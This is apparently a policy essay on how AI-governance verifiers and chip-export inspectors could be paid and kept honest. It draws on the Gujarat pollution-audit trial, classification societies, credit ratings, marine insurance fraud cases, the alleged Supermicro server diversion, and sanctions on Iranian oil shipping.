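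The rate for Hellas Naval Bureau is 71 times that for ABS. It is based on only six detentions, but with three it would still have been 35 times the ABS rate. Societies with the top grade also differ. In 2025 port officers blamed RINA for 46 faults serious enough to detain a ship, on 23,909 certificates, and ABS for seven on 21,252, about a sixth of RINA's rate.

Owners pay all of these societies, so payment by the client doesn't necessarily make a society's work bad. Neither does the profit motive, since Bureau Veritas is a listed company and still does well. But the societies' results differ partly because they class different ships, and no society in the table works under another payment system, so we can't tell from the figures whether even the best would be stricter if somebody else paid.

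### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure air and water pollution in three seasons each year and report to the state's pollution control board. The system already had safeguards like those people now propose for AI. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

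These rules did not work well. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try something else. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

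- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

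Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, only for comparison. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but according to the repeat readings only 41 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Auditors who invented figures presumably chose ones in this range because they were legal but unremarkable.

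Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement wasn't simply due to the researchers finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This makes sense because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. Some of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules.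 When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. If BIS ignored its auditors' findings, better audits would probably not change operators' behavior.

### Which change did the work?

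The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Testing every combination would have required sixteen groups, and dividing 473 plants among them would have left about thirty in each, too few to measure the effects well.

The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the pay helped, but the timing was not randomized, so something else may have changed too. When the colleges began repeating readings at plants under the old rules, auditors whose readings had recently been checked became more accurate there as well.

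Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work, even with some checks. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The Gujarat results therefore don't support a central fund or random assignment on its own. The old rules already included rotation and the threat of decertification, and auditors still filed false reports. The same could happen under the FRONTIER Act, which relies heavily on the threat to revoke a verifier's licence.

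The whole package would suit chip counting rather well, since a second inspector can repeat the count, but it would be much harder to use for a judgment that a developer is safe enough. A second verifier can give another opinion, but no measurement can show which of the two is right, so nobody would know whom to pay the bonus.

### Credit ratings

Pollution auditors in Gujarat were small firms that charged little, and a large verifier with a reputation to protect might behave better. Credit-rating agencies are a useful test because they are large, famous and usually paid by the companies whose bonds they rate.

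Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. Its ratings had been lower than Moody's, but after the switch they rose and the difference disappeared. Although Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh before, the increase was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where one would expect a conflict of interest to show.

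Later research supports the same conclusion. As Duflo and colleagues report, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A difference in methods alone would not obviously explain why the gap was larger in those cases.

Griffin and Tang (2011) found that even within a single rating agency, the team that monitored complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. So it may help to separate the people who judge a client from those who sell to it, whoever pays.

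### What shipping has tried

The shipping industry has mostly left owners to pay for inspection and tried to reduce what they gain by switching classification societies. Under the IACS transfer procedure, once the surveyor in the example has made the $400,000 repair a condition of class, the owner can't avoid the repair by moving the ship to another IACS member.

The rule has less effect before the surveyor writes the condition down. The owner can still press for a longer deadline or just a note in the file, and can still threaten to move the other 39 ships, which have nothing wrong with them. Although a ship's defects follow it to the new society, the owner can still get away from a strict surveyor by switching.

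The IACS procedure also binds only IACS members, and the societies with the worst rates in the Paris table are all outside the association. An owner who can't satisfy a member may go to one of those societies instead. That helps port officers choose which ships to inspect, but it doesn't make the ships safer for their crews.

Shared quality audits have a different weakness when a society pays its own auditor, just as a shipowner pays the society. These audits also mainly check whether surveyors follow procedure. RINA set a clear deadline for measuring the Erika's thinning beams, so its paperwork might well have looked fine to an auditor.

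Inspectors from the European Maritime Safety Agency are a better check because they don't depend on the societies for fees. The European Commission can fine a society up to 5 per cent of its turnover, which is €30 million for a society with a turnover of €600 million. If being lenient with a big client protects €2 million a year in fees for five years, the society gains €10 million, so the fine deters it only if the chance of paying the full amount is above one in three. Losing recognition would hurt the society far more, but recognition is hard to withdraw from a large society.

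It is hard to say how well these reforms have worked. Cariou and Wolff published their study in 2011, too soon to test the EU laws of 2009, and governments introduced several reforms close together, which makes their effects difficult to separate. The Paris MoU saw a decline in some societies' work in 2025, which is not encouraging.

### A verifier with five clients

An AI verifier would depend on each client far more than a classification society does. Suppose an IVO has five developers as clients, each paying $20 million a year, and makes a profit of $10 million after costs of $90 million. If one developer is unhappy with a report and goes to a competitor, the IVO loses a fifth of its income. It had been spending $18 million a year on that client, mostly on specialist staff, and can save only half of that in the first year, so its profit becomes a loss of $1 million. By comparison, an owner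 with 40 ships would supply 0.4 per cent of the fees of a society with 10,000 similar ships.

The IVO would also struggle to replace the client, because very few companies are large enough to fall under the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules. Having more verifiers makes this problem worse. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five, according to Weil. If five IVOs shared five frontier developers equally, each IVO would get all of its frontier income from a single client, though it could also work for smaller companies.

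The threat of losing its licence gives the IVO a reason to report honestly. If the licence is worth $10 million a year for ten years, losing it costs $100 million. Suppose a harsh report has an even chance of driving the client away. The IVO then expects honesty to cost it half of $11 million, or $5.5 million, in the first year. The threat outweighs this if the government has more than a 5.5 per cent chance of catching a dishonest report and revoking the licence. Officials could probably achieve that for a false chip count with a few surprise visits, but they might not for an over-optimistic safety verdict, because the IVO could always say that its judgement was reasonable.

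Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but restrict what auditors and developers can do. Both would have to disclose their financial ties. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002, and call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors.

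### Four ways to pay

Each way of paying a verifier creates a conflict of its own.

| Who pays | Who chooses the verifier | Main advantage | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Simple, and needs no public money | The verifier fears losing its client |
| An insurer | The insurer | The payer loses money if the verifier misses an expensive fault | The insurer fears losing its client, and may keep faults quiet |
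| A fund financed by a levy on all developers | A lottery among accredited firms | A developer can't dismiss a strict verifier | The verifier gets work however badly it performs, unless someone checks |
| The government | The government | The verifier needs nothing from the developer | Officials may want the developer to succeed |

If developers keep paying for their own inspections, the simplest improvement is to make them pay in advance. Credit-rating agencies agreed to upfront payment in a 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general. Paying in advance stops a developer from withholding the fee when it dislikes the findings, but the verifier still has an incentive to please the developer so that it renews the contract the next year.

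Weil's proposal lets the insurer, which has its own money at risk, choose the verifier. But an insurer with five large clients doesn't want to lose one. Suppose a developer pays a premium of $40 million, and the insurer expects $25 million in claims and $5 million in costs, so it expects to make $10 million. Its verifier then finds a weakness that adds $5 million to the expected claims. The insurer can still expect to make $5 million if it keeps quiet, but it makes nothing if it insists on a repair and the developer leaves. The insurer's stake therefore protects the public only against faults that would add more to its expected claims than it earns from the client.

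The result also depends on who owns the insurer. A developer that owns its insurer, known as a captive, would still choose and pay the verifier. A mutual owned by five developers is better. If one member's carelessness leads to a $1 billion claim and each member bears a fifth, the other four would lose $800 million between them, so they have a strong reason to want that member inspected properly.

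The developers have less reason to be strict about a weakness they all share. Suppose a new containment rule would cost each of the five developers $50 million a year and save each $20 million in expected claims. All five would vote against it, even if it prevented far larger losses above the limit of their cover.

A levy with random assignment of verifiers is closest to what worked in Gujarat. Each developer or chip owner would pay a fixed amount into a fund, and a lottery would decide who inspected whom. A verifier's chance of work the next year would be the same whether its report was harsh or favorable. The lottery would also leave verifiers with little to gain from being thorough, so the fund would need to pay for repeat inspections and reward accuracy.

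This should be feasible for chips, where many firms could learn to do the work. It is more awkward for frontier developers. If only three firms were competent to assess them, each would return to the same developer about every three years and would learn the secrets of all that developer's competitors. A developer could also reward a friendly inspector with a well-paid job later, so the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose would still matter. Whoever decides which firms enter the lottery would also face a lot of lobbying.

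If the government pays, the verifier depends on the government's goodwill instead of the developer's. That government may use the developer's models in its armed forces or hope that the company will stay ahead of its Chinese rivals. Congress can also cut an inspector's budget after an embarrassing report. Charging the industry fees would make the budget steadier. But public bodies can come to depend on fees too, as the flag states that compete for shipowners have, so the total collected shouldn't vary with how many companies are happy with the service.

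For chips, the Gujarat package looks like the best of these, with BIS making the repeat visits. Each developer could reasonably keep an IVO that knows it well, while a levy pays for a second IVO, chosen by lottery, to repeat the most important tests without seeing the first one's conclusions. If the second IVO also cost $20 million a year, it would add $60 million over three years, or at most 0.6 per cent of what a developer under the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules spends on AI development in that time.

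## Can private inspectors detect deliberate deception?

Assigning auditors by lottery and paying them from a central fund can stop an operator from buying a lenient auditor, but the operator can still fool an honest one. The plants in Gujarat had little need to disguise their emissions, because many of their auditors didn't report them truthfully anyway. Better auditing would give a smuggler more reason to build convincing fakes. Marine insurers know this problem well, because an owner who scuttles a ship (sinks it deliberately) to claim the insurance has to make the loss look accidental.

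### How insurers investigate a suspicious loss

Investigators usually ask early whether the owner stood to gain from the loss. They compare the insured sum with the price the ship would have fetched, find out how much the owner owes, and check whether the owner has recently increased the cover or moved it to a new insurer. A motive by itself proves little, because many ships are insured for more than they are worth when ship prices fall, and very few of their owners sink one. The English judge Teare explained in *Brillante Virtuoso* (2019) that a motive can support a case of scuttling but isn't essential if the other evidence is clear enough.

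Investigators then compare the crew's story with records that the crew can't easily change. A voyage data recorder, the ship's version of an aircraft's black box, stores the ship's position, course and speed, along with sound from the bridge. Tracking signals, radio logs and port records can also confirm or contradict the story. Interviewers try to question crew members separately and soon after the loss, because people who have agreed on a false story often haven't agreed on its details.

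Engineers and fire experts look for where a fire or flood began and for valves that somebody opened. For cargo claims, investigators compare the cargo's papers with the suppliers' records and whatever remains of the cargo.

In an English court, the claimant must show that an event the policy covers, such as piracy, probably caused the loss. An insurer that alleges scuttling must prove that somebody deliberately destroyed the ship with the owner's consent. The test is still the balance of probabilities, but scuttling is a serious crime, so judges expect evidence nearly as strong as a criminal court would need. A plausible innocent explanation that fits the evidence defeats the allegation. However, the insurer doesn't have to explain everything. If the judge can't tell what happened, the claimant may lose for lack of proof, even though nobody has shown that the owner committed fraud.

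Insurers rarely have direct evidence of a plot, so they often look for several unlikely events that occurred together. If three independent events each had a one in ten chance of happening innocently, all three would happen innocently only once in a thousand times. The odds would be higher if the events shared an innocent cause, as they might if the captain were careless.

### A pirate attack off Aden

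Shortly before midnight on 5 July 2011, the tanker Brillante Virtuoso was drifting off Aden with a cargo of fuel oil for China. Seven masked, armed men approached in a small boat and said they were "security". The master let them aboard, although he was expecting three unarmed guards about five hours later. The men told him to go to Somalia, but the ship went south-west towards Djibouti, and for more than an hour none of them seemed to notice. After the engine stopped, they set off a firebomb in the engine room and left. The crew escaped to an American warship, and the fire damaged the tanker so badly that it was later scrapped.

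The owner, a company controlled by Mr Iliopoulos, claimed $77 million. The ship had cost $46 million in August 2008, just before the shipping market collapsed, and was worth about $13.5 million by the time of the fire. Iliopoulos's companies owed about $62 million to Piraeus Bank, which had sent them several notices of default. He therefore had a clear motive, though many shipowners were in financial difficulty that year.

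The voyage recorder helped expose a false story. Its recording of the bridge showed that the armed men had called themselves security, and a naval log from the morning after the attack recorded the same. But in their early statements, the master and the crew members who had dealt with the boat mostly said that the men had called themselves "the authorities". Teare concluded that somebody acting for Iliopoulos had asked them to say this. The word "security" cast doubt on the piracy story because genuine pirates would probably not have known that the ship was expecting guards. The owner had also withheld early statements in which other crew members mentioned security. In 2013 the insurers used the US Freedom of Information Act to obtain documents recording what the crew had first told the warship.

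The recorder would have been less useful on its own, because the master and the owner knew it was running, and Teare thought much of what it captured was an act. But the plotters failed to make the crew's statements match that act.

The fire had almost gone out by 10.30 the next morning, but by 12.30 it was burning strongly again, although a local salvage team was there to fight it. Photographs showed a broken drain cock on a diesel tank. Under cross-examination, the bank's own fire expert agreed that somebody must have gone in and released fuel deliberately. Teare found that the salvage team had revived the fire, and that Iliopoulos had planned the attack with the help of the master, the chief engineer and the head of the salvage team.

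The insurers took a long time to prove this. They first disputed whether the ship was a total loss, and alleged fraud only in March 2015. The next year another judge struck out the owner's claim because Iliopoulos had withheld an electronic archive of documents and lied about it. The bank continued with its own claim, which went to a 52-day trial. Teare dismissed it on 7 October 2019, eight years and three months after the fire. Nobody appealed, according to Kennedys' *Brillante Virtuoso*, a note by the insurers' lawyers.

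### The Lucona's cargo

The Lucona fraud involved the ship's cargo, so a certificate for the ship would not have helped detect it. Udo Proksch, a politically well-connected Viennese coffee-house owner, chartered the ship in 1977 to carry cargo listed as a uranium processing plant to the Far East. David Mearns, who later found the wreck, writes in *The Shipwreck Hunter* that Proksch insured the cargo for 31 million Swiss francs (about $18.5 million) with a company he chose because he expected it not to question the claim. The actual cargo included 288 tons of old coal-mining machinery and repainted equipment from a wheat mill.

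On 23 January 1977 a time bomb sank the Lucona in the Indian Ocean and killed six of the twelve people on board. Proksch claimed the insurance. Prosecutors charged him with murder and fraud in 1983, but several ministers obstructed the case. Police arrested him in 1985, but the authorities released him after the foreign minister endorsed forged documents in his favour. In October 1988 the Austrian parliament set up an inquiry. Proksch had already fled abroad by then, and police did not catch him until 1989. According to the Nationalrat's *Bericht des parlamentarischen Untersuchungsausschusses*, the inquiry's task was to examine how the authorities had handled the case and whether the army had supplied Proksch with explosives.

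At his trial Proksch suggested that a mine or a submarine could have sunk the *Lucona*, so the judge hired an American company to look for the wreck. *The Lucona Affair* (Mullen, 1991) describes how the company mapped the sea floor and sent down a remotely operated vehicle to photograph what it found. It found the ship on 31 January 1991 at a depth of 4,200 metres. Old mining machinery lay scattered nearby. The steel around the forward hold was bent outwards, so the explosion had happened inside the ship.

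Nobody could alter the wreck on the seabed, even though Proksch's friends could vouch for his papers. The court sentenced him to twenty years in prison in March 1991. According to Austria-Forum's *Lucona-Skandal*, the proceedings ended with a life sentence in 1992, fifteen years after the sinking.

Nobody can tell from cases like these how many owners get away with fraud. If investigators find nothing, the insurer pays and the loss is recorded as an accident. Ten proven frauds could come from eleven attempts or from two hundred. Mondaq's *Mortgagee Bank Scuttled* describes the Brillante Virtuoso as one of the rare cases in which insurers proved scuttling, but that could be because owners rarely scuttle ships or because insurers rarely manage to prove it. When the Norwegian cargo ship Birgo sank in a fjord in 1978, the first investigation was inconclusive, and it became clear only later that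 the owner had sunk it. Known cases of chip smuggling likewise don't show how much smuggling goes undetected.

### The Supermicro indictment

American prosecutors allege that smugglers have already staged a warehouse of AI servers to deceive inspectors. In March 2026 they charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds such servers: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The following account is from prosecutors, and only Sun has pleaded guilty.

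Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company they call Company-1 posed as the final customer for about $2.5 billion of servers from 2024 onwards. The servers held advanced Nvidia chips that require a licence to export to China. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, and brokers had them repacked in unmarked boxes for Chinese buyers. More than $510 million of servers allegedly reached China this way in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

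Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1 bought more, so they held up shipments and started audits. But according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang tried to get the holds removed. Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits, and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

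The group also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas so that auditors would see the right number of machines. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another person unpacking replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers, and repacking the replicas. The replicas were for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. According to Avellar's account of the allegations, one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer about servers that had already gone to China.

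On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. It has cut ties with all three and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

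Taiwan brought its own charges in August against nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees. Prosecutors accuse them of helping to forge documents to hide illegal exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). These charges are allegations too, and Sun's plea doesn't prove the case against anyone else.

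If the American allegations are true, the group prepared for a government inspector in much the same way as for a private one, so the case doesn't favour public inspectors over private ones. It is a reason to choose the auditor by lottery, which would make a friendly one much harder to arrange. But even an honest auditor would have been deceived if they checked only the stickers, because the expected serial numbers had allegedly been put on other machines.

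A marine insurer asking about motive would want to know why this company needed so many servers, and the alleged false leases provide a ready answer. At $50,000 a chip, $510 million buys about 10,000 chips, which would need more than 10 megawatts of electricity to run. An auditor could ask the landlord to confirm the lease and the electricity supplier to confirm the load. If the owner says the servers are still in their boxes, it should have a very good reason for storing half a billion dollars of equipment that ages quickly.

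### Ways to check chips, and ways to cheat

Checking documents is the cheapest method. Avellar suggests that auditors trace a random sample of chips through their licences, invoices, shipping papers and warehouse receipts. This should catch careless exporters, but a determined smuggler can forge the papers or sell through a chain of resellers that an American auditor can't easily follow. Records from a shipping company with no part in the sale are more useful than the buyer's own, for the same reason that the naval log was useful in the Brillante Virtuoso case.

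On a site visit, the inspector compares the machines with a list. BIS's export records may not be good enough for this, because they show how many chips a company has received over the years, which may differ from how many it should have now. The owner can deceive the inspector with replicas, moved labels or an impostor who answers the questions. Avellar recommends checking the identity of the company's representatives against names submitted in advance, looking for tampered labels and testing whether the equipment works. Testing the equipment seems the most valuable, because a replica that can run AI software would not be cheap to make.

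Video lets an inspector check a data centre without travelling there. The data centre can install fixed cameras, each within view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen, or an employee can carry a camera around while the inspector gives directions. The operator might replace the live video with AI-generated footage. The inspector can make this harder by asking for something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Even genuine video probably won't expose a replica that would fool an inspector in the room.

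BIS could also demand the chips themselves. Under Avellar's proposal, an owner would receive a list of randomly chosen serial numbers and have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. Because the choice is random, a smuggler can't prepare by keeping a few real chips. But a flight from southern China to Malaysia or Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a cooperative buyer might get a single chip back in time, though returning twenty at once would be much harder. The smuggler might also send a fake with the right serial number, so embassy staff would need to test the chips they received.

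Attestation largely solves the problem of stickers, because a replica doesn't have the genuine chip's secret key. A smuggler could try to extract the key, but it might be easier to put a small computer inside the replica that relays the inspector's question to the real chip in China and sends back the answer. An inspector on site could prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network before asking. A remote inspector would have to time the reply to detect the delay from relaying.

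Timing works because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a trusted server $t$ milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip can be no more than about $100t$ kilometres away by fibre, since the signal has to go there and back. Adding delay only makes the chip look further away, so a smuggler can't use it to make a distant chip look close. Avellar worries more that the smuggler could use an unusually fast connection.

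If ordinary internet connections in Thailand were so slow that a verifier had to accept any reply to a Bangkok server within 20 milliseconds, a chip 2,000 kilometres away could meet that limit over a direct fibre link. The Chinese city of Kunming is only about 1,300 kilometres from Bangkok, so a chip there could in principle reply in 13 milliseconds. A verifier could set a tighter limit with more trusted servers near the chips, but it would have to protect those servers from hackers. Avellar cites estimates of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of them. Nvidia is developing its own version of this location-checking technology, and a bill that passed a House committee in March 2026 would make the Commerce Department require some form of location checking for exported chips.

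Neither timing nor remote attestation would have revealed deception in Company-1's warehouses, because both would have received no response, which is normal for servers in boxes. BIS could close this gap by limiting how long an owner may keep chips in storage and by having inspectors switch on the contents of a few randomly chosen boxes.

### How many chips to test

Testing a server takes longer than reading its label, so it is helpful to know how few an inspector can get away with. The calculation is like the one for BIS's repeat visits, except that the inspector may fail to recognise a fake. If a share $m$ of the chips at a large site is missing or fake, and the inspector recognises each bad one with probability $r$, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one is

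$$1-(1-mr)^n$$

If 10 per cent of the chips are missing and the inspector always notices, 29 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If a replica stands in for each missing chip and the inspector recognises only one in five replicas, the chance falls to about 44 per cent. The inspector would need 149 checks to get back to 95 per cent.

Even 149 checks may not be enough, because the formula assumes that each replica gives the inspector an independent chance of detecting it. The replicas are likely to be identical, so an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. If one inspector in five could recognise them and the other four never could, 29 checks by one inspector would succeed only about 19 per cent of the time, and no number of further checks by the same person could raise this above 20 per cent. Sending a different inspector or using a better test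 would be more effective. If an on-site attestation check recognised nearly every replica, 29 checks would be sufficient again.

The inspector must choose which chips to check from the manufacturer's sales records, not from the machines in the hall. Otherwise an owner who had sold a tenth of the chips could show the other nine-tenths and pass every check. Inspectors also need more checks to detect a smaller number of hidden chips. A company that hid 5,000 of its 100,000 chips would have a 23 per cent chance of passing 29 checks, even if checking a hidden chip always exposed the deception.

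### Chips reported dead

An owner asked to produce a missing chip may say it broke and was scrapped. This is the closest thing in a data centre to an insurance claim, because the owner reports a loss and wants the inspector to accept it. The inspector can start by checking whether the number of reported losses is plausible.

Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would expect to replace 450 a year. If chips fail independently of one another, the standard deviation is

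$$\sqrt{100{,}000\times 0.0045\times 0.9955}\approx 21$$

A report of 600 dead chips is seven standard deviations above the expected number, far too many to be chance. A report of 490 is less than two standard deviations above, and about one honest operator in thirty would report at least that many, so it might justify a question but not an accusation. An operator that exaggerated by only 40 chips a year would take 125 years to collect the 5,000 in Scher and Thiergart's modest cluster.

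This calculation needs a reliable failure rate, but 0.45 per cent of 1,056 chips amounts to fewer than five replacements a year. Two more or two fewer would have changed the expected number for the larger fleet to about 640 or 260. If the true figure were 640, a report of 600 would look normal.

Failure rates also vary between sites, depending on heat, workload, the age of the chips and what the operator counts as a failure. Meta reported about 220 interruptions caused by faults in the chips or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. At that rate, the number of interruptions in a year would equal about 9 per cent of the number of chips. Many of those chips may have worked again after a restart or a repair, so the figure isn't comparable with the supercomputing centre's. But a dishonest operator could use this looser definition of failure to make a claim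 of 5,000 dead chips sound reasonable.

Chip failures may not be independent. A bad batch or a broken cooling system could destroy hundreds of chips in a week, so even a sharp rise in failures isn't proof of fraud. An inspector would do better to compare each site's failure rate with its own past rate, with rates at similar sites and with the manufacturer's records of warranty returns.

Verified disposal would avoid most of this guesswork. An owner that reported a chip dead would have to hand it to an inspector or return it to the manufacturer, who would confirm which chip it was and then destroy it or register the repair. Until then the chip would stay on the register and count as missing. Marine insurers have a similar safeguard: an insurer that pays for a total loss is entitled to take over whatever is left of the ship.

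An operator with 100,000 chips and the failure rate above would have to hand over about nine dead chips a week, which doesn't seem much of a burden. But a dead chip usually can't attest to its identity, so an owner might sell a working chip and hand in a cheap one with the same markings. The manufacturer could guard against this by opening a random sample of returned chips and comparing them with its production records. It should also make sure that chips it rejects can't be repaired, because a chip declared dead in Malaysia could otherwise be used again in China.

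### Diverted chips produce no claim

Insurers' success in exposing staged losses is weak evidence that they could find diverted chips, mainly because they investigate a loss when someone files a claim. The claimant has to explain the loss and can lose the claim by withholding documents, as Iliopoulos did. An owner who secretly sells 500 servers and keeps submitting inventories that look correct files no claim and gives no one a reason to investigate.

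A chip verifier would therefore have to create its own occasions to question owners. BIS could require owners to show at regular intervals that every licensed chip is still in place, and suspend further exports to any owner that missed a deadline. The owner would then have the burden of proof, as a claimant does in showing that an insured event caused the loss. The auditor could report that the owner had failed to account for, say, 400 chips without having to prove smuggling, and leave prosecutors to gather the much stronger evidence needed to convict anyone.

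Delay also does more harm in chip diversion than in insurance fraud. The insurers of the Brillante Virtuoso kept their $77 million during the litigation. The new owner of a diverted chip can keep using it during an investigation, and after eight years the chip would be close to worthless. So a rule that stops the next shipment within weeks may protect more than a conviction would.

Private investigators also had much official help in these cases. An English court ordered Iliopoulos to disclose documents, and an Austrian judge sent a search team to the Indian Ocean. A private auditor can establish that a server is a replica, but finding out where the real one went will usually require legal powers.

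## What happens when owners can do without the certificate?

Company-1 allegedly filled its warehouses with replicas because it still needed an American supplier to sell to it. An owner who needs nothing from the people who ask for certificates can go without inspection. Whether many owners would do this depends on what they lose when insurers, ports or suppliers turn them away, and the oil trade gives some idea of how large those losses can be.

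### Iran's oil exports in 2012

The EU agreed in January 2012 to stop buying Iranian oil. From 1 July it also banned European insurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil, even to buyers outside the EU, according to West P&I's *Iran Sanctions* (2012), a P&I club's notice to its members. European clubs insured most of the world's large tankers, so the ban could cut off shipments to refineries in Japan or South Korea.

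Iran's exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012. In *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013), the US Energy Information Administration called the insurance measures "particularly effective" because even Asian customers had to stop importing for a time.

But the loss of insurance can't explain the whole fall. EU countries had been buying 550,000 to 600,000 barrels a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Iran's oil exports* (2012), so the embargo alone could account for more than half of it. The timing doesn't fit well either, because AFP's *EU embargo already hurting Iran oil exports* (2012) reported in June that exports had already dropped by about 40 per cent while an exemption still let European clubs cover the tankers. Some shipowners may have pulled out before the deadline, but sanctions on Iran's central bank were also making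 the oil harder to pay for.

Petrochemicals are better evidence. Iran's weekly petrochemical exports fell from an average of 350,000 tons in 2011 to about 60,000 in May 2012, according to Insurance Journal's *Data Shows Iran Petro-Chemical Exports Plunge Due to EU Insurance Sanctions* (2012). A Singapore broker who had worked in the trade with Asia blamed the decline on the lack of proper insurance. The true fall may have been smaller, because some Iranian captains had switched off their tracking signals.

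Governments soon found ways around the ban. Japan offered state insurance of up to $7.6 billion, and its refiners kept importing, though in July they took only about half as much as a year earlier. South Korea had expected to import nothing, but Law (2012) reported that it followed Chinese buyers in asking Iran to deliver the oil on Iranian tankers, which made Iran responsible for the insurance. Iran's exports still averaged only 1.1 million barrels a day in the first nine months of 2013, according to EIA, but by then this was probably due in large part to American pressure on buyers.

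### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, several P&I clubs gave notice that they were cancelling some war cover in the Gulf. Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed at about the same time, and a naval information centre suggested that passage might now depend on insurance.

The cancellation of war risk cover in the Gulf probably had little effect on ship traffic. *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit* (Schuler, 2026) reported on 2 March that daily transits had already fallen from about 138 to as few as 28, but the cancellations didn't take effect until 5 March. The cancellations also didn't affect the clubs' main liability cover. One club's *Notice of Cancellation in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business* (Mertens, 2026) applied to secondary lines such as cover for charterers.

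War cover for the ships themselves was harder to get. Dyson (2026) reported on 3 March that owners found it almost impossible to buy for the strait, and that a week's cover elsewhere in the Gulf had risen from about 0.25 per cent of the ship's value to as much as 1 per cent. Two days later, *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages* (Schuler, 2026) reported that insurers were offering cover one voyage at a time. On 12 March, the UK P&I Club's *Extension of Cover for War Liabilities in the Persian/Arabian Gulf* (Beveridge, 2026) gave members 24 hours' notice that the club's optional war cover would no longer apply in the strait without prior approval.

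By mid-March the price had reached about 5 per cent of the ship's value, according to Claims Journal. For a $100 million tanker carrying two million barrels, that is $5 million, or $2.50 a barrel. Many cargo owners could have paid this, so the price alone doesn't explain why the ships stayed where they were.

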